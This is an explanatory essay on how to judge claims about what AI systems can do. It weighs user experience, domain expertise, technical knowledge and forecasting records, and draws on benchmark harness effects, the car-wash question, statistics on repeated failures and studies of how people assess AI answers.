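# How to judge arguments about what AI can do: personal experience, technical knowledge and the record of expert forecasts

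## Kinds of claim about AI and kinds of knowledge behind them

A capability claim is a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do now, does reliably, is useful for, can never do, or will do by some date. People base these claims on experience of using the systems, working in a field that is starting to use them, building them, or forecasting, and they often disagree. Judging a capability claim means working out exactly what it asserts, and then whether the speaker's kind of knowledge can support it.

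Suppose a tax accountant gave a chatbot a client's problem last spring, and its fluent answer cited a rule that does not exist. She now tells people that AI is useless for tax. An engineer at a company that trains AI models says that AI will be doing the accountant's job within three years. They could both be right or both be wrong, because her claim is about whether one product saved her any work on one afternoon, while his is about products that nobody has built yet.

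### Five claims

One good example is enough to show that an AI can do a task now. If a chatbot has correctly worked out a hard tax case, and could not have copied the answer or reached it by luck, then it can do such a case, even if it has failed ten times elsewhere. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't do the task, because it might have succeeded with another prompt or tool.

"The system does this task reliably" is a claim about how often it fails, and estimating that takes many trials. Twenty runs without a failure are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of almost 14%. Small failure rates also add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred independent steps without an error in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰).

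"It is useful for this" is a claim that working with the system is better than working without it, after counting the time spent checking its output. A tool that is right seven times in ten may save hours if wrong answers are obvious at a glance, but it saves nothing if finding an error takes as long as doing the work. A more capable system is also not always more useful. In *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and accepted that it was intelligent, but found it a step back in many forms of usefulness. He continued to work mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

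The claim "It can never do it" covers every future system of the kind in question, so no amount of testing present products can establish it. Only an in-principle argument could, by showing that such systems cannot do the task because of how they are built or trained. A single later success would refute the claim.

A claim that AI will do something by a certain date is a forecast. The engineer may mean that a system will be able to do every task in the accountant's week, or that firms will hand those tasks over, which also depends on price, law and who is liable for mistakes. He also gives no probability, so a listener can't tell whether this is a firm prediction or a hunch, and nobody can score him fairly afterwards.

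Four kinds of knowledge bear on these claims. User experience is what a person knows from using AI systems. Domain expertise is skill in the field where people want to use AI, such as medicine, mathematics or tax. Technical knowledge covers how developers build, train and test the systems. Forecasting skill is the ability to put well-judged probabilities on future events, and the best evidence of it is a record of scored predictions. A person with a proven record of accuracy in scored tournaments is called a superforecaster. One person can have several of these kinds of knowledge.

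| Claim | User experience | Domain expertise | Technical knowledge | Forecasting skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can do it now | Strong if the user saw a success, weak if a failure | Tells whether the output is correct | Tells whether a better set-up exists | Little |
| Does it reliably | Weak without a count of many attempts | Tells which errors are serious | Helps to design a fair test | Little |
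| Is useful for it | Strong, if the user compared results with and without AI | Strong: knows the work around the task | Little | Little |
| Can never do it | None | Little, except to define the task | The main source, through an argument that others can check | Little |
| Will do it by a date | Little | Tells what the job really consists of | Tells what developers are working on | The main source, with the other kinds as raw material |

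The accountant's claim belongs in the row on usefulness, where her knowledge is strong, though she bases it on a single trial. The engineer's claim belongs in the bottom row, where his knowledge is only part of what is needed.

### Why the builders have no list of abilities

The people who build an AI system have to find out what it can do, which may seem odd because the people who build ordinary software mostly don't. A programmer who wants a payroll program to handle overtime writes the rule for overtime, and anyone who can read the code can find it there.

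A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is made differently. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development. In pre-training, developers run an enormous quantity of text and other material through the network. The LLM predicts the text that comes next, and whenever it is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has a broad store of patterns but tends not to follow instructions.

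In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. For mathematics and code, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *Report* attributes much of the progress of 2025 to post-training and this extra work at the time of use.

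No one has to write down a rule for tax depreciation in this process. If the finished model can handle depreciation, that ability is spread across its weights, and people discover it by asking the model questions and checking the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

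The engineer knows what data went into a model and which tasks earned rewards, so he can form reasonable expectations about where the next model will improve. Reasoning models have advanced most clearly in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured science questions, where each step can be explicitly checked. But knowing these tendencies doesn't give him a full list of what a model can do. Nor does it justify inferring one ability from another, because the abilities of these systems are what the *Report* calls "jagged", meaning that a system may do very well on a difficult test and fail at some basic task. Whether the design of LLMs sets firm limits on them is a separate dispute about in-principle arguments.

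### What a test result refers to

Arguments about AI rely heavily on test results because people have to discover a system's abilities by testing it. The most common kind of result is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score different AI systems. By the end of 2025, the leading models scored above 90% on one well-known collection of undergraduate-level exam questions. But systems often do better on benchmarks than in real work, a problem the *Report* calls an "evaluation gap". Some models' training data included the test questions, and many benchmarks cover only a narrow set of tasks. A high score on bar-exam questions therefore supports a claim about how well a system answers such questions, but only a weaker claim about how well it would practice law.

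A time horizon expresses the difficulty of a task as the time it takes skilled people. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, often 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not measure how long the model itself runs, and the same model has a shorter horizon at a stricter success rate. The *Report* cites an estimate that the difficulty of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. METR, a research organisation known for this measure, found faster recent growth in its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

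Two more terms describe the conditions of a test. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation means choosing prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look incapable. This may have happened during the accountant's afternoon, but her description alone isn't enough to tell.

The harness can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of how efficiently AI learns new skills, tested the model on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and even the goal by acting, and the score compares the number of actions they take with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best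 score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The lower figure comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The higher result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

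The 62.7% and 99.9% runs differed in reasoning effort as well as memory arrangements, with the first set to "max" and the second to "high". On this test, though, the memory arrangements affected the score more than the effort setting did. At max effort, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. At high effort, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best score in the Standard harness.

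OpenAI had made a similar finding that summer with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a staff review of the model's failed games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When staff kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but it describes the mechanism in enough detail for others to check, and the September results from ARC Prize point the same way.

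Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes, and neither is more real than the other. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies, and adds that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) ought to manage under those conditions. By AGI it means a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. OpenAI recommends settings like those in its products because they match real use. The Standard score is more useful for comparing how well models decide for themselves what to remember, while the other is more useful to someone who plans to use the product with OpenAI's settings.

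It is a mistake to compare scores obtained with different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that press coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the proper comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large jump. TNW also reports a complaint from two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, about "benchmaxxing", their word for re-running an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves. The best result from many configurations can overstate what an ordinary user will get, whereas poor elicitation, such as a single careless attempt, understates it.

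Comparisons with people need the same care. ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, while OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Both can be true, because people can solve every environment even if a typical person wouldn't play all of them efficiently. "Human level" on this test could therefore refer to either figure.

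The date of a claim about AI matters as much as the harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February using evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By late July, OpenAI was writing that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. If the developer's own account is correct, a fair summary of expert opinion went out of date in about half a year.

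A usable capability claim therefore names the system, its tools, the date, the task and the success rate. "GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness, scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's semi-private games in September 2026" is clumsy, but a reader can check it and see what it leaves out. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and that it is not claiming the model is AGI. The claim "Astra learns new things like a human" omits these details and limits. The accountant's claim omits which chatbot she used, whether it could look up the tax code, and how many problems she gave it.

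### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Often no such particulars are available, and the listener has only someone's considered impression to go on. The most useful account of when to rely on one is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), written by two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who made good snap judgements, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting judgements that were confident and wrong. They agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition.

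Experience produces reliable intuitive judgment only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has been able to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. In one study, nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infants with a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how they did it, but researchers who questioned them closely found a set of real signs, some of them absent from the medical literature. Nurses could learn these signs because they soon found out whether they were right. Stock prices offer no comparable cues, because if public information could predict a price, the price would already reflect it. Even decades of practice may therefore not teach a trader to predict them.

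In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected the patients himself and his record looked excellent.

Two further findings bear on arguments about AI. Expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks in their job and unskilled at others, and find it hard to tell which are which. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, because it often reflects how consistent a person's information is, and flimsy, repetitive information can be very consistent. Other researchers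 share this view of expertise. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

The conditions apply to judgements that rest on the speaker's experience alone. If the engineer produces a well-designed test, a listener can examine the test instead of relying on the engineer's intuition.

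The conditions hold for some users of AI more than others. A programmer who asks for code and runs it learns within seconds about many of its faults, though some bugs surface only later. A person who asks a medical question and cannot check the reply gets no feedback or, worse, misleading feedback like the typhoid doctor's, because a user who accepts a fluent wrong answer remembers it as a success. Regularity is also a problem, because the systems' abilities are uneven across tasks, they can give different answers to the same question, and companies replace the models. Cues that a user learned on an old or free version may therefore mislead them about a current one.

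The accountant does well by this standard on tax questions. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists accounting among the professions in which real expertise develops. Her statement that the chatbot's rule does not exist is therefore close to decisive. But her practice has taught her nothing about the pace of AI development. If she goes on to say that machines will never do tax, she has gone past the limit of her expertise, the kind of limit that fractionated experts fail to notice.

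The engineer gets quick, clear feedback on training runs and test scores, so his sense of whether a training method will work may be very good. But he has had almost no feedback on predictions about how accountancy firms will change over three years. He is like the financial analysts in Kahneman and Klein's paper, who may judge a company's commercial prospects well but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced.

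Forecasters get feedback when their predictions are scored, which is the main reason to take a good record seriously. But a tournament can score only questions that resolve while it runs, so the feedback concerns the near future. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is nearly hopeless for anyone. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. It is an open question whether AI is as unpredictable as politics. AI test results have followed fairly steady trends, which is some reason to think they can be forecast, but AI's effects on a profession also depend on firms, courts and customers, and seem more like the questions Tetlock studied.

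### Doing a thing and talking about it

Kahneman and Klein's conditions leave a gap for claims that draw on two fields. A claim about AI in tax needs experience of both tax accountancy and training AI models, and hardly anyone has practised both. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans worked on the similar problem of whose knowledge should count in technical decisions that affect the public. Their 2002 paper, *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with people who contribute to it.

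Collins and Evans take their central case from the sociologist Brian Wynne. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the Cumbrian fells in England, and government scientists had to advise on the sheep there. The local farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and some had long experience of grazing near a nuclear plant. The scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice. Collins and Evans count the farmers' knowledge as contributory expertise, in some respects greater than the scientists' own. By the same reasoning, they hold that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their specialism, which would apply to a famous physicist's opinion of chatbots.

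Interactional expertise is hard to acquire. Collins, who is not a physicist, spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, until he could argue with the project's director about noise in the detectors. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that someone immersed in a field's talk can come to understand it as well as practitioners do for the purpose of technical judgement, without being able to do the work. They present the strongest version of this claim as a bold conjecture, and admit that they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people's command of the language of the sighted. They expected to find a limit there and were surprised to find none. They also concede that the conjecture is hard to prove or disprove, so it is safer to use the distinction between understanding a field and being able to do its work than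 to rely on the strong claim.

Weaker kinds of knowledge rank below these levels. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their later book, puts "beer-mat knowledge" at the bottom. An example is knowing how a bishop moves, which does not make anyone a chess player. "An LLM only predicts the next word" is often beer-mat knowledge. It is roughly true of pre-training, but a person can repeat it without being able to say what it implies for any particular task.

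Across the four kinds of knowledge, the distinction between contributory and interactional expertise does not follow job titles. The accountant has contributory expertise in tax, and the engineer has it in building models. Using AI well is also a skill, and an engineer who trains models all day may be worse at getting a sound tax memo from one than an accountant who has spent six months doing so. A journalist who has covered AI laboratories for years may have interactional expertise in the technology, enough to tell whether an engineer's argument is standard or eccentric, but have no record as a forecaster.

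Collins and Evans add that two bodies of expertise can be combined if one side learns the other's language, and that only the side that has learned it can take responsibility for combining them. The radiation scientists needed to understand the farmers, who did not have to become scientists themselves. If the engineer at the dinner has never spent enough time with accountants to learn what they do besides filling in returns, such as drawing the facts out of a vague client or deciding how much risk to sign for, his forecast covers only the part of the accountant's job that he can picture.

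## Judging what someone saw when they used an AI system

Most people who argue about AI have used it, and many of their claims come from what they saw it do. The accountant saw a chatbot cite a tax rule that does not exist. She left out which model she used and when, what tools and settings it had, how many times she tried, why she picked that problem, and who checked the answer. How far her story supports a wider claim depends on these details, which a listener can usually get by asking.

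A question about a car wash shows how much they matter. In a post that spread early in 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon described telling four AI products that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asking whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car had to be there to be washed. The post drew more than 900 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where some people concluded that LLMs cannot infer the unstated conditions that humans take for granted.

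### Which model, and when

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, used the car-wash question in an April 2026 post about a growing gap in how people understand AI. He described two groups who talk past each other. People in the first tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year and still judge AI by the mistakes it made. People in the second pay for the newest coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and use them for technical work. A coding agent is a model that can run commands and edit files on a computer. Karpathy wrote that the best ones could spend an hour restructuring a whole body of code while ChatGPT's voice mode was still getting simple questions wrong.

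Willison (2026), who quoted the post on his weblog, added that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff date, it gave April 2024. People might reasonably expect the voice mode to use the company's best model, so many were probably judging 2024 technology without knowing it.

Karpathy did not think that paying for a better model would close the gap. He wrote that progress had been most dramatic in programming, mathematics and research, and much less noticeable in search, writing and advice. One reason was that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits code, whereas writing is much harder to score. The other was that business customers pay most for technical work, so AI companies put their effort there. Someone who uses an expensive subscription only to draft letters may therefore see little improvement, and may be right that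 the model has improved little at that task.

Usage figures fit his description of the first group. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, from July 2026, gives OpenAI's count of more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly one in eighteen. Nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most commonly to look up basic information, and only a small fraction of subscribers run coding agents. Few people, then, have seen the strongest systems at work. Establishing whether free users think less of AI because of the version they use would take a survey that recorded both people's opinions and the version they had used.

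The use of old models also doesn't fully explain the car-wash failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been out for only about five months when Jo (2026) asked it the question in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, and it answered wrongly all 20 times.

Heavy users have blind spots too. Karpathy wrote that his second group suffers most from "AI psychosis", apparently meaning that the recent progress has carried them away, and he belongs to that group. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that he told a podcast he spends 16 hours a day issuing commands to swarms of agents. Such a person sees AI mainly in the fields where training works best, and may expect it to do as well elsewhere. Axios also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. They may have learned to use the tools better, but people who got poor results may also have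 given up before becoming experienced. Regular users can also misjudge their results, as developers did when they estimated how much time AI saved them on their own work.

### What tools and settings

Jo, an independent researcher with an interview-coaching product, became interested in the car-wash question because the product answered "drive" while every standalone model Jo tried answered "walk". The product sent the model several layers of instructions with each question, and Jo wanted to know which layer changed the answer. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question, with the distance changed to 100 metres, 20 times in each of six set-ups.

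When Jo asked only the question, the model never recommended driving in its first answer. Telling it to act as an expert adviser changed nothing. When Jo added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it got 6 of 20 right. Jo then replaced those facts with an instruction to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result before concluding, and the model got 17 of 20 right. In all 17 it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described the task in terms of the person. With all the additions to the prompt combined, it got all 20 right.

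This was a pilot study of one question and one model, by someone testing prompts from their own product. But a rise from 0 to 17 out of 20 is far too large to be due to chance, and it came from changing only the instructions.

Instructions can also keep a model from showing an ability it has. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model gave 100 correct answers out of 100 when the prompt contained only the interview method. When the same method was part of longer prompts like those in commercial products, the model scored 0 of 20 with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Companies that build products on a model usually add such instructions where users can't see them, so a customer who reports that "Claude can't do this" may have seen the effect of the instructions rather than a limit of the model.

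### Why one success counts for more than one failure

A system can do a task if there is some workable set-up in which it does it. Jo's 17 correct answers show that there is one. The 20 failures show only that the model fails when given the bare question, and anyone who had stopped there would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't do the task.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of a model's ability if it could have come from luck, training text or the user's help. The car-wash question has two possible answers, so a coin would get it right half the time and a single "drive" proves little. Seventeen or more correct answers out of 20 are stronger evidence, because a coin would do that well in only about one in 800 sets of 20 tosses. The answer may also have been in the model's training text. The car-wash question is now famous enough for this to have happened with later models, so a new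 question of the same type would test them better. And the user may have done the hard part. When Jo responded to wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model that had been given only the bare question corrected itself 19 times out of 20. Jo concedes that this follow-up was leading.

Repeated failures do say something about a system, and a short calculation gives the amount. Suppose that the system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

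*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After five failures in a row, the upper bound on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. If the true rate were any higher, five straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

Someone who gives up after five failures therefore can't rule out a system that works nearly half the time.

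The bound applies only to the system and set-up that produced the failures. For Sonnet 4.5 with the bare question, the bound is 14%, yet the same model succeeded 85% of the time once Jo added the interview method. The calculation also requires independent attempts. Five rewordings in one conversation are not independent, because the model's earlier answers remain in the text it is continuing and influence what it writes next. Starting a new conversation for each attempt avoids this.

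A single failure is better evidence about how reliable a system is than about what it can do. A system that gets 95% of problems right would fail on a first and only attempt one time in twenty. The accountant's bad answer is therefore fair evidence against the claim that her chatbot, as she used it, gets 95% of such problems right, but it is very weak evidence that the chatbot cannot do tax.

### How the tasks were chosen

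That reasoning holds only if the accountant brought an ordinary problem. If she had picked the hardest case in her files to try to make the chatbot fail, its failure would be weak evidence of how it would do on her usual work.

Stories about AI that reach a wide audience have nearly always been selected in some way. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users asked one question a week and one answer in ten thousand were absurd, people would have 90,000 absurd answers to share every week. Selection can also make a system look better than it is. A system that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If a company shows only the successful run, it truthfully demonstrates that the system can do the task, but viewers may badly overestimate how often it succeeds.

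Researchers sometimes select failures on purpose. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions modelled on the original, each with an impossibility hidden among distracting numbers. One type involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the impossibility and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%.

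Wu and colleagues first tried each question on a strong model and kept it only if that model failed. When the model answered a naturally worded question correctly, they had another model rewrite the question to hide the trap better. The best model's error rate of almost half therefore doesn't mean that it gets everyday questions wrong that often. Wu and colleagues state that the collection is meant to expose weaknesses and does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. The scores do show that recent models had this weakness, some much more than others.

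The researchers also asked models about the same impossibilities without the distracting task, and the models usually showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Simple changes to the prompt prevented many of the failures. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the common sense but the prompts failed to elicit it. This agrees with Jo's result, but someone who asks a question in the ordinary way may still get a bad answer and follow it.

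### Who checked the answers

Checking can go wrong even when the right answer is obvious. Jo's first scoring program searched each reply for the words "walk" and "drive" and marked a reply as ambiguous if it contained both. Almost any sensible reply discusses both options, so every set-up scored 0%, including those that later scored 85% and 100%. The differences appeared only after Jo rewrote the program to look for the recommendation itself.

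Ordinary users have a harder problem, because they often ask about things they don't know. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

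The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it assigns internally to its answer. Users normally don't see this probability. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the standard explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

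Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

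Encouragingly, people responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments used models that are now old. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, making the task harder than it is in everyday use. Most participants were not specialists in the subjects, whereas the accountant could check a tax rule for herself.

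The models' side of the comparison has not changed much since. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that models' confidence separates right from wrong factual answers with an AUC of mostly 0.70 to 0.85, which is well above guessing but far from a dependable warning. In one example from the paper, a model could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers.

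### What people infer from one answer

A user who has judged a few answers correctly still has to guess how the system will do on everything else. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make this guess the human generalization function. They argue that how useful a model is depends partly on this function, because people decide which questions to give the model.

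They illustrate the point with two imaginary models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model does at least as well as the first on any fixed test. Suppose people try both. They see that the first is good only for arithmetic, use it only for that, and get no wrong answers. They see the second solve a multivariable problem, assume it can do all mathematics, and give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

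Real users do seem to make assumptions of this sort. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, and still did after seeing evidence against it.

To measure such inferences, Vafa and colleagues recruited people online and asked them how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how an LLM had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The change in their estimate showed what they had inferred. The questions came from 79 tasks in two established benchmarks, ranging from school subjects and law to puzzles chosen for being hard for LLMs. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so in later rounds the researchers favoured pairs more likely to produce a change. They collected 18,972 judgements.

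The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when a person would revise an estimate, and applied it to 10,000 random pairs of questions. The predicted probability of a revision averaged 0.46 when the LLM had got the first question wrong and 0.32 when it had got it right. These are predictions about people, but the survey answers followed the same pattern. Reacting more strongly to errors can be reasonable, since someone who expects right answers learns more from a wrong one.

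Finally, the researchers compared these predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight LLMs. They imagined a user who asks the model a question only when confident enough that it will answer correctly. With a confidence threshold of 50%, which suits tasks where mistakes do little harm, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 99%, which gives wrong answers 99 times the weight of right ones, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the most capable models can do worse when mistakes do serious harm, because they lead people to expect too much.

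The ranking only weakly supports that conclusion. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the scores are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The low scores across all the models are more informative. At this threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so a score near 0.38 means that people's estimated confidence in a right answer still averaged roughly 60% on those questions.

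All of this evidence comes from models from 2023 or earlier and people who had seen only one answer. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, and users may since have learned how uneven the systems' performance is.

The closest recent study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), looks at a related question. It showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

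People bid less after seeing more errors, with an average of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at easy things is harder to predict. The average bids were $0.23 for easy diagrams and $0.25 for hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against assuming that silly mistakes always damage people's trust more than other mistakes do, though it doesn't contradict Vafa and colleagues, who measured beliefs about other kinds of question.

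The average bid also fell by less than the value of using the tool. If the tool kept working at the rate participants had seen, a chance to use it was worth about $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five in ten. Some caution may have been reasonable, because participants had to write their own descriptions and could lose money, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20.

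### When using AI does teach people about it

Some users have learned to recognise AI-written text very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read English non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro wrote the rest, using the headlines of real articles.

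Four of the readers either did not use LLMs or did not use them for writing. In the first 60 articles, they caught 57% of the AI-written ones but also mistook about half of the human-written ones for AI, which is little better than chance. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. The other five readers often used LLMs for writing or editing. In the same 60 articles, they caught 93% of the AI-written ones and mistook only 3% or 4% of the human-written ones for AI. Across all 300 articles in the study, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once, even though some of the AI-written articles had been rewritten to disguise them.

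The readers' comments explain part of the difference. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. The experienced ones knew which words AI overuses, and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes.

Nine people are too few to show how common this skill is. Russell and colleagues also found one excellent reader first and then recruited four more with a similar background, so the five may already have been unusually good with language. Other work gives reason to doubt that being around AI is enough to develop the skill. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a study by Chein and colleagues in which general reasoning ability predicted who could spot AI text, but smartphone and social media use did not.

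Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether feedback helps people tell AI writing from human writing. They showed 254 people pairs of short Czech passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was the human one. A randomly chosen half learned after each pair whether they had been right, and averaged 65.1% correct. The rest learned their results only at the end, and averaged 55.4%. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair in the group with feedback, and did not improve in the other group.

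Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without it, participants made the most errors when they were most confident, and did worse than chance at that level. Several were repeatedly wrong, probably because they were following a mistaken rule and had no feedback to correct it. How often people used AI in daily life did not predict their accuracy in either group.

This last finding seems to conflict with the near-perfect record of the five frequent users. The Czech passages were only about 100 words long, while the English articles ran to as many as 1,000, but the way people use AI probably matters more than this difference in length. Russell and colleagues gave their readers no feedback during the study, but people who edit AI drafts for a living know where each draft came from. They have in effect read hundreds of labelled examples, which they can compare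 with the human writing they know. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes or directions has little reason to study its style. Nobody has tested this explanation on the five readers, but it fits the Czech result and Kahneman and Klein's condition that intuition needs clear feedback.

It also explains why the same people could become good at recognising AI prose but remain poor at judging whether it is true. They know who wrote a draft, but often never learn whether its facts were right. When a speaker claims to have a feel for what AI gets right, a useful question is therefore how they discovered its mistakes.

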